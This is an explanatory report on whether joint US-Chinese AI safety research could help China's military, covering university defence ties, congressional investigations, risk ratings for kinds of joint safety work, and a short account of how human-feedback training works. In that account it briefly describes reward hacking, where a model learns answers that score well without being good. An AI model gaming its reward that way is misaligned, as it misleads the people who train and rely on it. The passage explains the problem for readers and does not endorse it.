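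Some universities won many more PLA contracts than their ASPI risk ratings would suggest. ASPI rated Beijing Jiaotong University medium risk and Tsinghua very high risk, but each won seven contracts. East China Normal University was rated low risk but won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. One of Beijing Jiaotong's contracts was for analysing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think this was probably meant to help assess how robust certain systems are. Many AI safety researchers study similar problems, so the PLA is already buying some safety-related research from Chinese universities.

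The 43% figure has limits. McFaul and colleagues used the ratings from before the September 2025 revision, so the current tracker may miss fewer suppliers. ASPI meant its ratings to measure a university's overall closeness to the military and security agencies, not to predict its sales of AI. Because all 51 universities were known suppliers, the comparison can't measure how often a high rating leads someone to reject a harmless partner.

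### A university is not a laboratory

A real drawback of rejecting a partner over its university's military work is that the partner may be harmless. Military work in one laboratory is weak evidence about an unrelated one at the same university. Shanghai Jiao Tong's hypersonics research took place in a materials laboratory. Peking University's four major defence laboratories work on radiochemistry, simulations of high-energy-density physics (the study of matter under extreme pressure and heat), microelectronics and making tiny devices. A computer scientist at either university who studies whether chatbots tell the truth may never have met anyone from these laboratories.

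The evidence is harder to interpret for AI laboratories. ASPI lists Peking University's Key Laboratory of Machine Perception among laboratories that do dual-use research but "might not be dedicated defence laboratories". A possible partner would have to look at the laboratory's projects and funding to learn more.

American universities have sometimes ended partnerships with whole institutions anyway. After a congressional committee criticised research ties with China's defence sector in September 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of California, Berkeley ended one with Tsinghua. Ending a partnership removes a source of risk, but it may also end safe projects within it.

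Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, looked more narrowly at American collaborations with laboratories that the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. They found 45 such laboratories with American co-authors, and nearly 1,800 joint papers published between January 2019 and July 2025. Stoff had earlier counted about 27,000 American papers written with any Chinese institution that belonged to the military or supported defence research, over a period six months shorter. Screening by designated laboratory therefore flags about 7% as many papers.

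The other 93% were not necessarily safe. Stoff and colleagues point out that many laboratories without the designation also do defence research, including classified work, and that China's criteria for awarding it are unclear. Most designated laboratories leave "defence" out of their official English names, so a researcher who searches only in English could miss a connection that is obvious in Chinese.

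The wider university still matters because people move within it and eventually leave. More than 4% of Peking University's 2023 undergraduates who found jobs went to the defence and military sector. This is a small share, but an ordinary research group could still train someone who later works on weapons. University managers may also ask a laboratory to help with a military project, even if the laboratory has never done one before.

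A foreign researcher considering a project at Tsinghua should therefore ask who funds the laboratory, who else can use its data and computers, and whether any of its students have military sponsors. ASPI recommends a similar approach. It says that its tracker is "not a blacklist" and that people should not use it to profile individuals.

### How often do Americans and Chinese write safety papers together?

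Only a minority of American safety papers have Chinese co-authors, although China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Their yearly comparison stops at 2022 because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete, so it is unclear whether collaboration has grown or shrunk since then. Chinese researchers have published much more on the safety of advanced models, which may have led to more joint papers, but tighter American rules may have had the opposite effect.

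The figures also count papers by country, so they don't show how many involved a university with PLA contracts. Some very probably did, given how many of China's main safety centres have military ties. To count them, someone would have to match the authors' laboratories, by their Chinese names, against procurement records and lists of defence laboratories. Even a match would show only that a co-author worked near a military project, not that the joint research contributed to it.

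## Has earlier joint research with Chinese partners reached the military?

Some earlier joint research has probably helped the PLA, mainly by training people who went on to do military work. But most of the public evidence is lists of papers, which show who worked together but rarely what happened to the results. Little of this evidence concerns AI, and none of the prominent cases is about AI safety.

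The main evidence comes from *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report released in September 2025 by the Republican majority of the US House Select Committee on China. It identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged US Defense Department support and involved Chinese partners. In more than 700 of them, just over half, at least one partner belonged to what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base".

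### How the committee counted

The committee searched Dimensions, a commercial database of research publications, for papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and listed a Chinese institution. It then searched other sources, mostly in Chinese, for links between the institutions or co-authors and the military, classified projects, or the state programmes that recruit scientists from abroad.

The headline figure of 700 papers uses a broad definition of the defence base. It covers PLA bodies, state-owned arms makers, the Seven Sons, laboratories that the government designates for defence work, the security services, and every university that China's defence-science agency, SASTIND, helps to supervise. There are about 60 of these universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University, according to the House Select Committee on China's *CCP on the Quad* (2024). A Peking University chemist who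 has had no contact with the military therefore counts as a defence-linked partner, and the figure doesn't separate such people from engineers in missile laboratories.

Published counts of the defence grants that funded the papers differ. The Associated Press reported some 700 grants, worth more than $2.5 billion, but the committee's own report mentions "over 300". A press release, House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the number of defence-linked papers at about 800. Whichever counts are right, $2.5 billion overstates what the Pentagon spent on working with China, because it is the value of whole grants, and a grant usually pays for much more than one paper.

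The 2024 report, which the committee wrote with the House education committee, covered a longer period:

| | 2024 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2014–2024 | June 2023–June 2025 |
| Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors | more than 8,800 | about 1,400 |
| Papers with defence-linked partners | more than 2,000 | more than 700 |
| Defence-linked share | about 23% | just over 50% |

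*The 2024 share is worked out from the report's counts.*

The two periods overlap, and the committee may have searched more thoroughly the second time, so the last row is not good evidence of a sudden rise in risky partnerships.

### Ties, relevance and use

People who cite these reports often treat three findings as one, though each is harder to establish than the last: that a co-author's institution has military ties, that the research is relevant to the military, and that the military has used it.

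Two papers in the 2025 report show how much the first two findings can differ. Researchers from Washington University in St. Louis wrote them with Peng Cheng Laboratory, the Chinese AI centre on the US Entity List. The House Select Committee on China describes at length the laboratory's ranges for practising cyber attack and defence. The papers are about how neurons in macaques behave while the animals search for something by sight, and the committee doesn't suggest a military application for this research.

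A 2023 paper on robot swarms is much more clearly relevant to the military. The US Navy's global research office funded it, and it had co-authors from Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. The researchers studied how large groups of robots hold formation and organise themselves into hierarchies. PLA units have asked contractors for software to control drone swarms, so there is clearly military demand for this kind of work, but that doesn't show whether anyone in the PLA used or needed this paper.

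### An AI case, step by step

The committee's first case study, and the most useful one for AI, is a 2025 paper on decision-making by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State in the US, and Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong in China. The US Navy, the US Army and NASA helped fund it. The committee believes the work has direct uses in autonomous systems, electronic warfare, cyber defence and surveillance.

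The paper is mathematical. An earlier version, *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* (Duan, Savas and colleagues, 2021), is free to read and sets out the problem and the solution. A Markov decision process models a situation in which someone repeatedly chooses an action and chance partly determines what happens next. Suppose there are two such models of the same system, with the same possible states and actions but different probabilities, and nobody knows which is correct. The researchers wanted to know whether some way of choosing actions (a "policy") would eventually reveal the true model.

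They measured how hard the models are to tell apart with a number called the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

*B*(*t*, *π*) = Σ √(*P*₁(*h*) × *P*₂(*h*))

Here *h* is a possible history of states and actions up to step *t*, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of that history under each model when the decision-maker follows policy *π*. The sum runs over all possible histories. *B* is 1 if each history has the same probability under both models, and 0 if no history is possible under both. The chance of picking the wrong model shrinks to zero if and only if *B* does. If each step reduced *B* by 10%, *B* would fall to about 0.005 after 50 steps. The chance of a wrong choice would be at most 0.3%, assuming the two models started out equally likely. Duan and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that checks whether a suitable policy exists and constructs one if it does. They also extended the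 method to more than two models.

What does the case show about the PLA?

Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong both have institutional ties to China's defense sector. Beihang has been on the US Entity List since 2001, and Shanghai Jiao Tong is one of the universities that SASTIND, the state defense industry agency, helps to supervise.

The evidence of military relevance is weaker. The title of the Navy's grant, "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", shows why the Navy was interested. But Duan and colleagues suggest using their method in medicine, computer intrusion detection and product recommendations for shoppers. A general method for working out which model is correct could help in any of these areas as well as in the military ones, so it is dual-use in the same way as much of statistics.

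There is no evidence of use. The committee doesn't cite a Chinese weapon, contract or military project that draws on the paper.

The dates also weaken the case. Duan and colleagues posted their version in December 2021, about eight months before the Navy grant began and well over a year before the Army one. In that version, all five authors gave addresses in the United States or Britain. The Chinese affiliations appear on the 2025 version, probably because some authors had since taken jobs in China, although the later version could also have added co-authors. PLA engineers could have downloaded the method from the 2021 version more than three years before the paper that worried the committee came out.

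The committee also thinks the project may have broken a law that limits NASA's cooperation with China. That would be a serious violation, but it wouldn't mean that the PLA had gained anything. If some authors did move, the skills they took with them were probably the more important transfer, and a ban on joint papers wouldn't have prevented it.

### Stronger cases, outside AI

The committee's evidence is better on hypersonic flight and advanced materials.

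A Duke University professor who studies how air flow bends and shakes aircraft structures worked on Pentagon-funded research for many years. Around 2019, he set up a joint laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons. Two of the Chinese university's academics had already studied with him. One was with him from 2009 to 2015 and has led defence projects on closely related problems such as panel vibration in supersonic air flow. The other came as a visiting scholar in 2013, when he already belonged to a Chinese defence laboratory.

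This is good evidence that people with American training did military research on similar problems. The House Select Committee on China goes further and concludes that American technology and know-how were "likely" diverted to the PLA. That seems fair for general skills, though the committee can't point to a particular technique that ended up in a weapon. Chinese records often replace part of a project's title with "XXX", which the committee takes as a sign of classified work. These omissions also make it very hard to trace what the project used.

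In another case, a scientist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also led a team at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute for nine years. The case rests on Chinese news articles that linked the team's nitrogen research to powerful new explosives. One article said that metallic nitrogen "is expected to" produce a fourth generation of nuclear weapons. The committee describes such articles as crediting the team with "enabling breakthroughs" in those weapons, a much stronger claim than a journalist's prediction.

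The most direct evidence is a document that the committee attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body. It describes an American professor's 12-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology and says the partnership led China to develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". This is much harder to dismiss than co-authorship alone, because a Chinese institution appears to be acknowledging a military benefit. However, the document reads like a commendation, so it may exaggerate, and the extracts don't name a weapon or estimate what China would have achieved without the professor.

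In a later report, *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on China wrote about the students whom American universities admit. It argued that research isn't harmless just because it is "fundamental", meaning that the researchers intend to publish it openly. That is reasonable, and the Duke case supports it. But the committee also wrote that its earlier case studies "already show" Pentagon-funded research "fueling PLA programs" in AI, hypersonics and explosives. The AI cases in *Fox in the Henhouse* show only military ties and possible military relevance.

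### Partnerships that ended

Several universities decided to close or leave their joint institutes in China under pressure from the committee. During the 2024 investigation, Georgia Tech decided to end its Shenzhen institute, and Berkeley began giving up its share of the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute shortly before that report came out. Michigan announced in January 2025 that it would close its institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong. The committee's chairman had written to Michigan's president about the Chinese university's military ties, according to the Office of Rep. John Moolenaar's *University of Michigan To End Joint Institute with Chinese University* (2025).

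The issues at Michigan went beyond research. AsAmNews (2025) reported that the decision followed federal charges against five students with links to Shanghai Jiao Tong, who had photographed a military exercise. By October 2025, the House Select Committee on China was also praising Pittsburgh, Oakland University and Detroit Mercy for ending partnerships (*Universities Step Up, End China Ties*, 2025).

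Berkeley and Georgia Tech did not accept that they had helped the PLA, and they disputed many of the 2024 findings, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Research Aided Chinese Military Technology, House Republicans Say*. A Georgia Tech vice president told Radio Free Asia, in *Specter of China hovers over US colleges* (2024), that the university's institute existed for education and had nothing to do with military research. An American scientist involved in such projects said the research was at an early stage and entirely public. China's embassy accused the lawmakers of using national security as a pretext for blocking normal exchanges.

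These replies deal with only part of the worry, because a researcher can publish everything and still train someone who later designs missiles. Berkeley also said it left partly because it lacked visibility into research at the Shenzhen institute. That lends some support to the committee's concern about oversight, since a university can't offer much assurance about work it can't see.

The House Select Committee on China, however, sometimes infers too much from a partner's other activities. In September 2025 it published *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties*, a follow-up report on joint institutes. One of the report's complaints about NYU Shanghai, according to NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), is that a physics laboratory at the campus's Chinese partner university works with a state-owned missile and space company. This is a reason to ask questions about joint physics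 research, but it is weak evidence about the rest of a campus with nearly 1,500 students.

Closing these institutes had drawbacks, though they are hard to measure. According to Picciano's blog post *University of Michigan ends 20-year partnership in China!*, Michigan's institute had funded joint biomedical and energy research and trained science and engineering students. Several hundred students at Georgia Tech's institute will be the last to complete its degrees. Radio Free Asia also reported that only about 800 Americans studied in China in 2024, compared with 11,000 before the pandemic, though the pandemic surely explains part of the fall.

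The committee rejects the argument that American researchers get as much from these partnerships as they give because, to its knowledge, nobody has done a comprehensive study of defence research to test it. Nobody has systematically asked the lead researchers whether their Chinese partners gave them data, equipment or techniques that they lacked. It is fair to criticise universities for asserting a mutual benefit without this evidence, but the same criticism applies to anyone who assumes that the United States loses little by leaving. The committee's investigators told the Associated Press that they want to end only the collaborations with links to China's military and its research base, but the committee defines that base so broadly that many of China's best universities would be excluded.

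### What would the PLA have had anyway?

The PLA can use much AI research without a foreign partner. Anyone can read a paper posted online, as the decision-making case shows, and many AI papers come with code.

The Chinese military can also use finished models. In 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions described a military chatbot they had built on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Some PLA units have since asked contractors for systems that run on open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Closed models provide only limited protection, since Reuters found military researchers training their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

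This evidence weakens the case against joint projects that would produce only a public paper or a modest improvement to a model that the PLA can already download. It doesn't show that collaboration adds nothing. The House Select Committee on China's best argument is that a partner learns things that never appear in the published paper.

Some of what partners gain from joint research is tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people pick up by working with experts and struggle to write down. Partners see the failed experiments that papers usually leave out, handle the raw data and learn which details matter. They can ask leading researchers questions while the work is under way, and may get feedback on their own parallel projects. They also find out early where a field is heading and, in Pentagon-funded work, what the American military is willing to pay for.

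A case at Duke shows why early access matters. In 2006 a Duke laboratory built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged his professors to work with a laboratory in China, and he allegedly passed it Duke's unpublished research. The Chinese laboratory would have learned much of the science from Duke's publications anyway, but later. Duke lost patents, royalties and the chance to publish some of its findings first. By 2018, Chinese state media were reporting mass production of similar materials for stealth.

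A partner who sees a result six months before everyone else gains at most a six-month lead on it, while training can remain useful for a whole career. So a short project between established scientists who plan to publish quickly probably helps a military less than a joint doctoral programme does, even if the project produces more papers.

It is unclear how well the lessons from hypersonics apply to AI safety. Wind tunnels and specialised materials laboratories are scarce, so access to one can be valuable in itself. Many AI safety experiments need only a computer and an open-weight model. But experience with the largest models is also scarce, and a project that gave a partner that experience would resemble the Duke laboratory more than the decision-making paper.

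### How could anyone measure the difference?

The committee's figures can't measure what the partnerships added, because they count only papers with Chinese partners and include no comparison group.

Researchers could match each joint paper with a similar American paper that had no Chinese co-author, then count how often PLA-linked scientists cited each one in later papers and patents, excluding self-citations. If they cited both groups equally often, the research probably reached the military mainly through publication. The partnership may have mattered if they cited the joint papers much more, although a difference could also arise because Chinese scientists choose American partners whose work already interests the PLA.

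Citation counts would miss most of the effect of training. To measure that, researchers would need to follow students and visiting scholars from joint projects and compare their careers with those of similar people who stayed in China. The Duke case is suggestive, but the committee picked it because it looked alarming. A proper sample would also include visitors who went home and never did military work.

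Researchers could study tacit skill more directly by giving one team only a published paper, letting another team also consult its authors, and timing how long each takes to reproduce the result. This would be fairly cheap in AI safety and could be done before anyone started a sensitive project with a Chinese partner.

The House Select Committee on China wants the Pentagon to conduct damage assessments, checking whether results from the affected grants moved into controlled or classified American programmes and whether the same advances reached the PLA. Many of the papers lack grant numbers, which would make this harder. According to the committee, the Pentagon tightened its grant rules in December 2025 and scheduled assessments to start within 45 days.

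Such assessments could be much better evidence of use than a search for co-authors. Assessors would still need to establish when the PLA obtained each advance and whether the PLA had another source for it. Some of the answers are probably in classified Chinese records, which outside researchers can't see and American intelligence agencies would be reluctant to discuss.

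## By what routes could a safety project help a rival's military?

A joint safety project could help a rival's military by making AI more capable, by revealing secrets, or by giving the rival a chance to sabotage or misuse shared equipment. It could also make AI dependable enough for commanders to use, even if it became no more powerful. Assessments of joint research cover dependability much less than capability.

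### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of doing technical safety research with a rival.

Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. RAND, an American research organisation, reports in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) that discoveries by interpretability researchers have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs for AI systems. The new systems were no safer. A country that wanted such gains for itself would regret sharing the research.

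Joint work can also help the rival more than the country that shares. Suppose one country has a good test of whether an AI model can assist with cyber attacks, and its rival doesn't. RAND points out that developers could use such a test to train a model in the same skills, so sharing it would give the rival a training tool that the first country already has.

A project may reveal secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in detail. Their foreign partners would then learn its weak points too.

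Finally, a partner might use its access to commit sabotage. If two countries jointly built a tool for checking compliance with an AI agreement, one of them might hide a flaw in it that let its own systems pass falsely. This example comes from Bucknall and colleagues, whose examples of sabotage are all hypothetical. Chinese participants would have the same reason to worry about American ones.

Safety work can also reveal how far a country's AI research has advanced. A laboratory can give a verified warning about a dangerous capability only after seeing evidence of it, so others can infer something about the laboratory's progress from the warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a competitor may respond to a warning by making its next research investment sooner. In the model, advanced laboratories lose the most when competitors speed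 up, so they withhold warnings more often.

Ding's results are still fairly encouraging. If a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, because the laboratory wouldn't choose to send a warning that increased it. This guarantee can fail if the laboratory has other rewards for sending warnings. A narrower, confidential channel can also reduce how much each warning spurs the competitor on.

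Learning about a rival's progress does not always make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* models a race in which countries compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close.

### Which projects look safest?

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors, all at Western institutions, judged how serious each risk would be in four areas of safety work:

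| | Improves AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

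*Protocols are written procedures and agreed good practice, such as standards for reporting incidents.*

Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols and verification as less risky than evaluations and infrastructure. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, and designers can often limit a verification mechanism to facts that both sides have agreed to check. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid evaluations and infrastructure.

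The ratings are expert judgements based on earlier studies, historical examples and basic game theory. The researchers did not measure how much any project had helped a rival. They gave no probabilities, so "moderate" could mean a fairly likely small loss or an unlikely large one. They also left the benefits of each area for later research and did not rate interpretability, alignment or robustness as separate areas.

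No rating is higher than moderate, but many depend on the partners avoiding sensitive subjects. Protocols, for example, score "minimal" for exposing secrets partly because the partners could leave out anything related to national security. The table's ratings therefore apply to fairly well-designed projects, and a careless project on protocols could be riskier than a careful one on evaluations.

The ratings also mostly cover what a project might produce. They don't account for whether a particular partner has a path to the PLA, which can matter more than the research topic.

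### Shared software and shared computers

The "infrastructure" category includes things with very different risks, from free software to supercomputers.

Inspect, from what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are software frameworks for testing AI models. An international network of AI safety institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise. A framework runs the test, but its users supply the questions, so two countries can share the software and keep their sensitive questions private. General research software could also speed up work on more capable AI, but so much of it already exists that one more package would probably add little.

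A shared computing cluster would be a much bigger step. Some safety experiments involve models so large that they need a great deal of computing power, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could share the cost, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN. The cluster could also be used to test verification mechanisms. But a partner could use the same machines to train a military model, and countries that built the cluster on top of existing national systems might have to reveal how those systems work.

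Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing a cluster makes it easier for the other partners to notice such misuse. That depends on what the cluster logs and who can read the logs. For instance, a log of how many chips a job used wouldn't show what the resulting model was for.

The PLA also can't download computing power the way it can download software. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced chips designed by American companies. Time on a cluster would therefore add more to what the PLA already has than a testing framework would. A "moderate" rating seems too high for published testing software and may be too low for a cluster that partners can use without close supervision.

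### RAND's case against technical cooperation

RAND is more wary of technical work than Bucknall and colleagues are. In a January 2025 commentary, it supports talking to Chinese experts about AI safety but argues that much safety technology is dual-use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the raters could reward loyalty to Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom and equality. RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

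RAND says that a lead of even a few months in these techniques could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up. It accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's excellent AI researchers will discover most of them anyway.

RAND's answer is convincing for unpublished methods and for tacit skill, but much weaker for research that the partners intend to publish straight away.

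RAND disagrees with Bucknall and colleagues less than it seems to. RAND's examples of dual-use technology come from training models, testing them and studying how they work. None involves verification, the technical area that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe, so the examples don't show that rivals should avoid all technical research.

RAND also warns that, even if AI becomes no more capable, sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials once had a similar worry about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons.

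### Why reliability has military value

Armies hesitate to use AI that they can't trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention that safety research might make a system more suitable for use, but they don't rate this possibility separately. Ordinary performance tests can easily miss this kind of improvement. A benchmark usually measures how many tasks a model gets right under test conditions, but a commander also needs to know what the model will do when an enemy is jamming its sensors.

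Suppose a commander values each success at one point and each failure, such as an attack on friendly troops, at minus nine. The system is worth using only if it works more than 90% of the time. The commander would therefore start using it if its success rate rose from 88% to 92%, but not if it made the much larger improvement from 50% to 80%.

Chinese military writing suggests that trust is a real obstacle. For Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, the CSET researcher studied 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed barriers to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of them and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Their complaints would be familiar to any AI safety researcher:

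- Commanders may not trust a recommendation that the system can't explain.
- An enemy can fool a neural network with inputs designed to cause mistakes.
- A system trained on too little data may fail in new situations, and China has little combat data because it hasn't fought a war for more than four decades.
- The PLA's standards and testing practices aren't good enough.

According to one article, poor reliability could make AI harder to use in military settings. The analyst Josh Baughman made a similar point about generative AI, which produces text and images. He said "you need to have that trust" because lives are at stake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reported that the PLA seemed to agree.

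Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA. Some had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have affected what they wrote. The articles are also at least four years old, and the PLA has since asked for AI in almost every field that CSET examined. But those requests were mostly for small, quick projects, and an army can buy many prototypes without trusting them in a war.

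### What the PLA already buys

Some of the PLA's contracts look a lot like safety research. For example, McFaul and colleagues report that Beijing Jiaotong University's contract to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning also covered a "verification environment".

The method isn't clear from the contract's title, but one common way to measure uncertainty is to train several neural networks on the same task and see whether they agree. If five networks score a turn that a drone might make at 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, they agree that the turn is a fairly good idea. If they score it at 1, 3, 8, 12 and 16, the average is still 8, but they disagree so much that the drone probably shouldn't rely on the average. A safety researcher could use this disagreement to decide when the system should hand control to a person, and a military engineer could use it in the same way. A verification environment,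 often a simulation, would let either of them check whether this warning appears when it should.

The PLA buys other kinds of testing too. A subsidiary of China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation won a contract to develop measures for verifying how well a drone's sensing equipment performs. Probasco and colleagues also found a request for a deepfake detector that included three benchmark datasets, similar to those civilian researchers use to test such tools.

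These contracts show that the PLA wants to measure and improve reliability, but not that it needs foreign help. A military that can already hire Chinese universities for this work would gain less from a joint project, unless the foreign partner knew something those universities didn't.

### A warning from rocketry

An American dispute in the 1990s shows that help with reliability can be controversial even when it adds nothing to performance. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket crashed just after take-off and destroyed an American-built satellite. Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. A review team that included engineers from the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes doubted this explanation and suggested other faults to test for. After more tests, the Chinese engineers found the fault in a different part of the system.

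The US government hadn't licensed the review, and rockets that launch satellites have a lot in common with missiles. A congressional committee investigated. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, the committee found that China's rockets and missiles may have become more reliable but gained no range, payload capacity or accuracy. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* attributes the same reading of the findings to Representative Spratt, a committee member.

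But CRS's *China*, a chronology of the affair, notes that at least three classified studies reportedly found that the help had harmed US national security. It also records that, after failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 successful commercial launches in a row.

It is hard to know how much of this success China owed to the Americans. Beijing insisted that its own scientists had found the fault, and they might well have found it later without the review. But a team of US officials who examined the case in 1998 worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western experts diagnose failures and could apply those methods to other rockets and missiles. The same worry applies to AI, because a partner that learns how to diagnose failures in AI systems can use that skill on military systems outside the project.

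### Wouldn't more reliable military AI be safer for everyone?

Supporters of joint research can reply that a rival's unreliable AI also endangers other countries. A faulty system might mistake a civilian ship for a warship or a false alarm for an attack. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick studied share this fear. One warned that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely, and another worried about the use of AI in nuclear command and early warning.

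*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares some AI safety research to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus collaborate despite competing for customers. The comparison works well for civilian AI but less well for weapons. Boeing may lose some sales if Airbus makes its aircraft safer and people fly more, but nobody is in greater danger. The PLA's adversaries, however, may be in greater danger if its AI becomes more reliable and the PLA uses it more, even if there are fewer accidents.

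There may not be fewer accidents, either. The expected number is

*accidents* = *n* × *f*

where *n* is how many times the military uses a system and *f* is the share of uses that end in an accident. If safety research halves *f*, accidents fall only if *n* less than doubles.

Suppose a commander needs a system to work more than 90% of the time, and every failure counts as an accident. At 88% reliability, the system stays in the laboratory and causes no accidents in the field. At 92%, the commander uses it 1,000 times and it fails 80 times, so the improvement raises accidents from zero to 80. If the army had been going to use the system 1,000 times anyway, the same improvement would have cut accidents from 120 to 80.

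Much depends on whether the PLA would use unreliable AI without outside help, and there are reasons to think it would. The Chinese authors called AI a "double-edged sword" but seemed to favour developing it anyway, because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning future wars. The PLA also wants AI to make up for weaknesses in its officers, which gives it a reason to accept an imperfect system. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants became more likely to choose unsafe development once a competitor had done so, even if they weren't generally inclined to take risks. Many Chinese defence experts believe China is behind the United States. But the experiment's participants, unlike generals, didn't have to answer for a failed weapon.

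Theoretical work gives some support to the opposite view. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a country that is behind its rival in a risky technology. If the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the country isn't very capable, it doesn't use the technology until it catches up, so help that lets it catch up could lead it to use the technology. A capable country that is behind a bitter rival may not wait, and China is certainly capable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, also reports the idea that investment in safety can raise risk by encouraging countries to deploy immature systems sooner.

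The safety benefit should be larger when the PLA already uses a system, or will use it anyway, and when the system's failures could hurt other countries. If China already relied on AI to warn of nuclear attack, almost everyone would be better off if that AI gave fewer false alarms. If people still did that job, the same improvement might persuade China to automate it.

Safety research should help a military more when distrust is the main thing keeping a system out of service, or when a weapon's effectiveness depends partly on its reliability. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA asking for technology to help missiles tell their targets from background clutter. Making that technology more reliable might mean fewer bystanders are hit, but the missiles would also hit more of their targets, so a country that expected to be a target wouldn't want to help.

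Researchers often can't choose which of these uses they support. A general method for making image recognition more robust could improve a missile as well as an early-warning system. If they publish the method, the PLA can try it in both.

Governments could deal with some military accidents more directly, through talks. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States and China discuss the responsible use of AI in military decisions, to reduce the chance of miscalculation. They doubt that the two countries will make binding commitments, but think talks could help establish minimum technical standards. Such talks could make the PLA more confident about using the AI it has, even without teaching it how to build better AI. RAND acknowledges that even non-technical cooperation can have this effect.

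## Is joint work on interpretability, alignment and robustness risky?

Joint research in these areas can be fairly safe if the partners study publicly downloadable models and publish their findings. The risk is much higher if a partner gets access to a leading company's unreleased model, or if the project helps a system resist an enemy's attempts to fool it. Robustness research needs the most care because armed forces can often use its results with little change.

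Nobody seems to have published a risk rating for joint work in any of the three areas. Bucknall and colleagues left them out of their ratings and suggested that others extend the analysis. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) comes closest, listing safety topics that American and Chinese experts could discuss with little risk of spreading dangerous capabilities. But the list is for Track II dialogues, which are talks between people who don't officially represent their governments, and a joint experiment usually teaches a partner more than a conversation does.

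### How human feedback changed language models

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it knows a lot but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers fix much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
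2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. A common version assumes that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. If A scores two points more than B, people should prefer it about 88% of the time.
3. The original model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

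Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Otherwise it may learn to produce strange answers that score well without being good, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

People tend to prefer answers that are correct, clear and relevant, and to mark down insulting or dangerous ones. A reward model combines these judgements into one number, so training a language model on it improves behaviour and usefulness together. Much of the gain in usefulness comes from easier access to knowledge already in the model. Guest and Williams point out that a model that is easier to steer is less likely to cause an accident but more useful to whoever steers it, including a geopolitical rival.

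Teaching a Chinese partner the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback would give the PLA almost nothing it can't already get, because researchers published the method years ago and it is now standard practice. Companies keep more valuable things private, such as their data on which responses people prefer, their reward models and their techniques for preventing reward hacking.

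Alignment includes much more than human feedback. Guest and Williams thought some kinds of alignment work would do little to make AI more useful: stopping systems from seeking excessive power, detecting hazardous behavior, and keeping several systems safe when they interact. Their example of a bad interaction is the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets.

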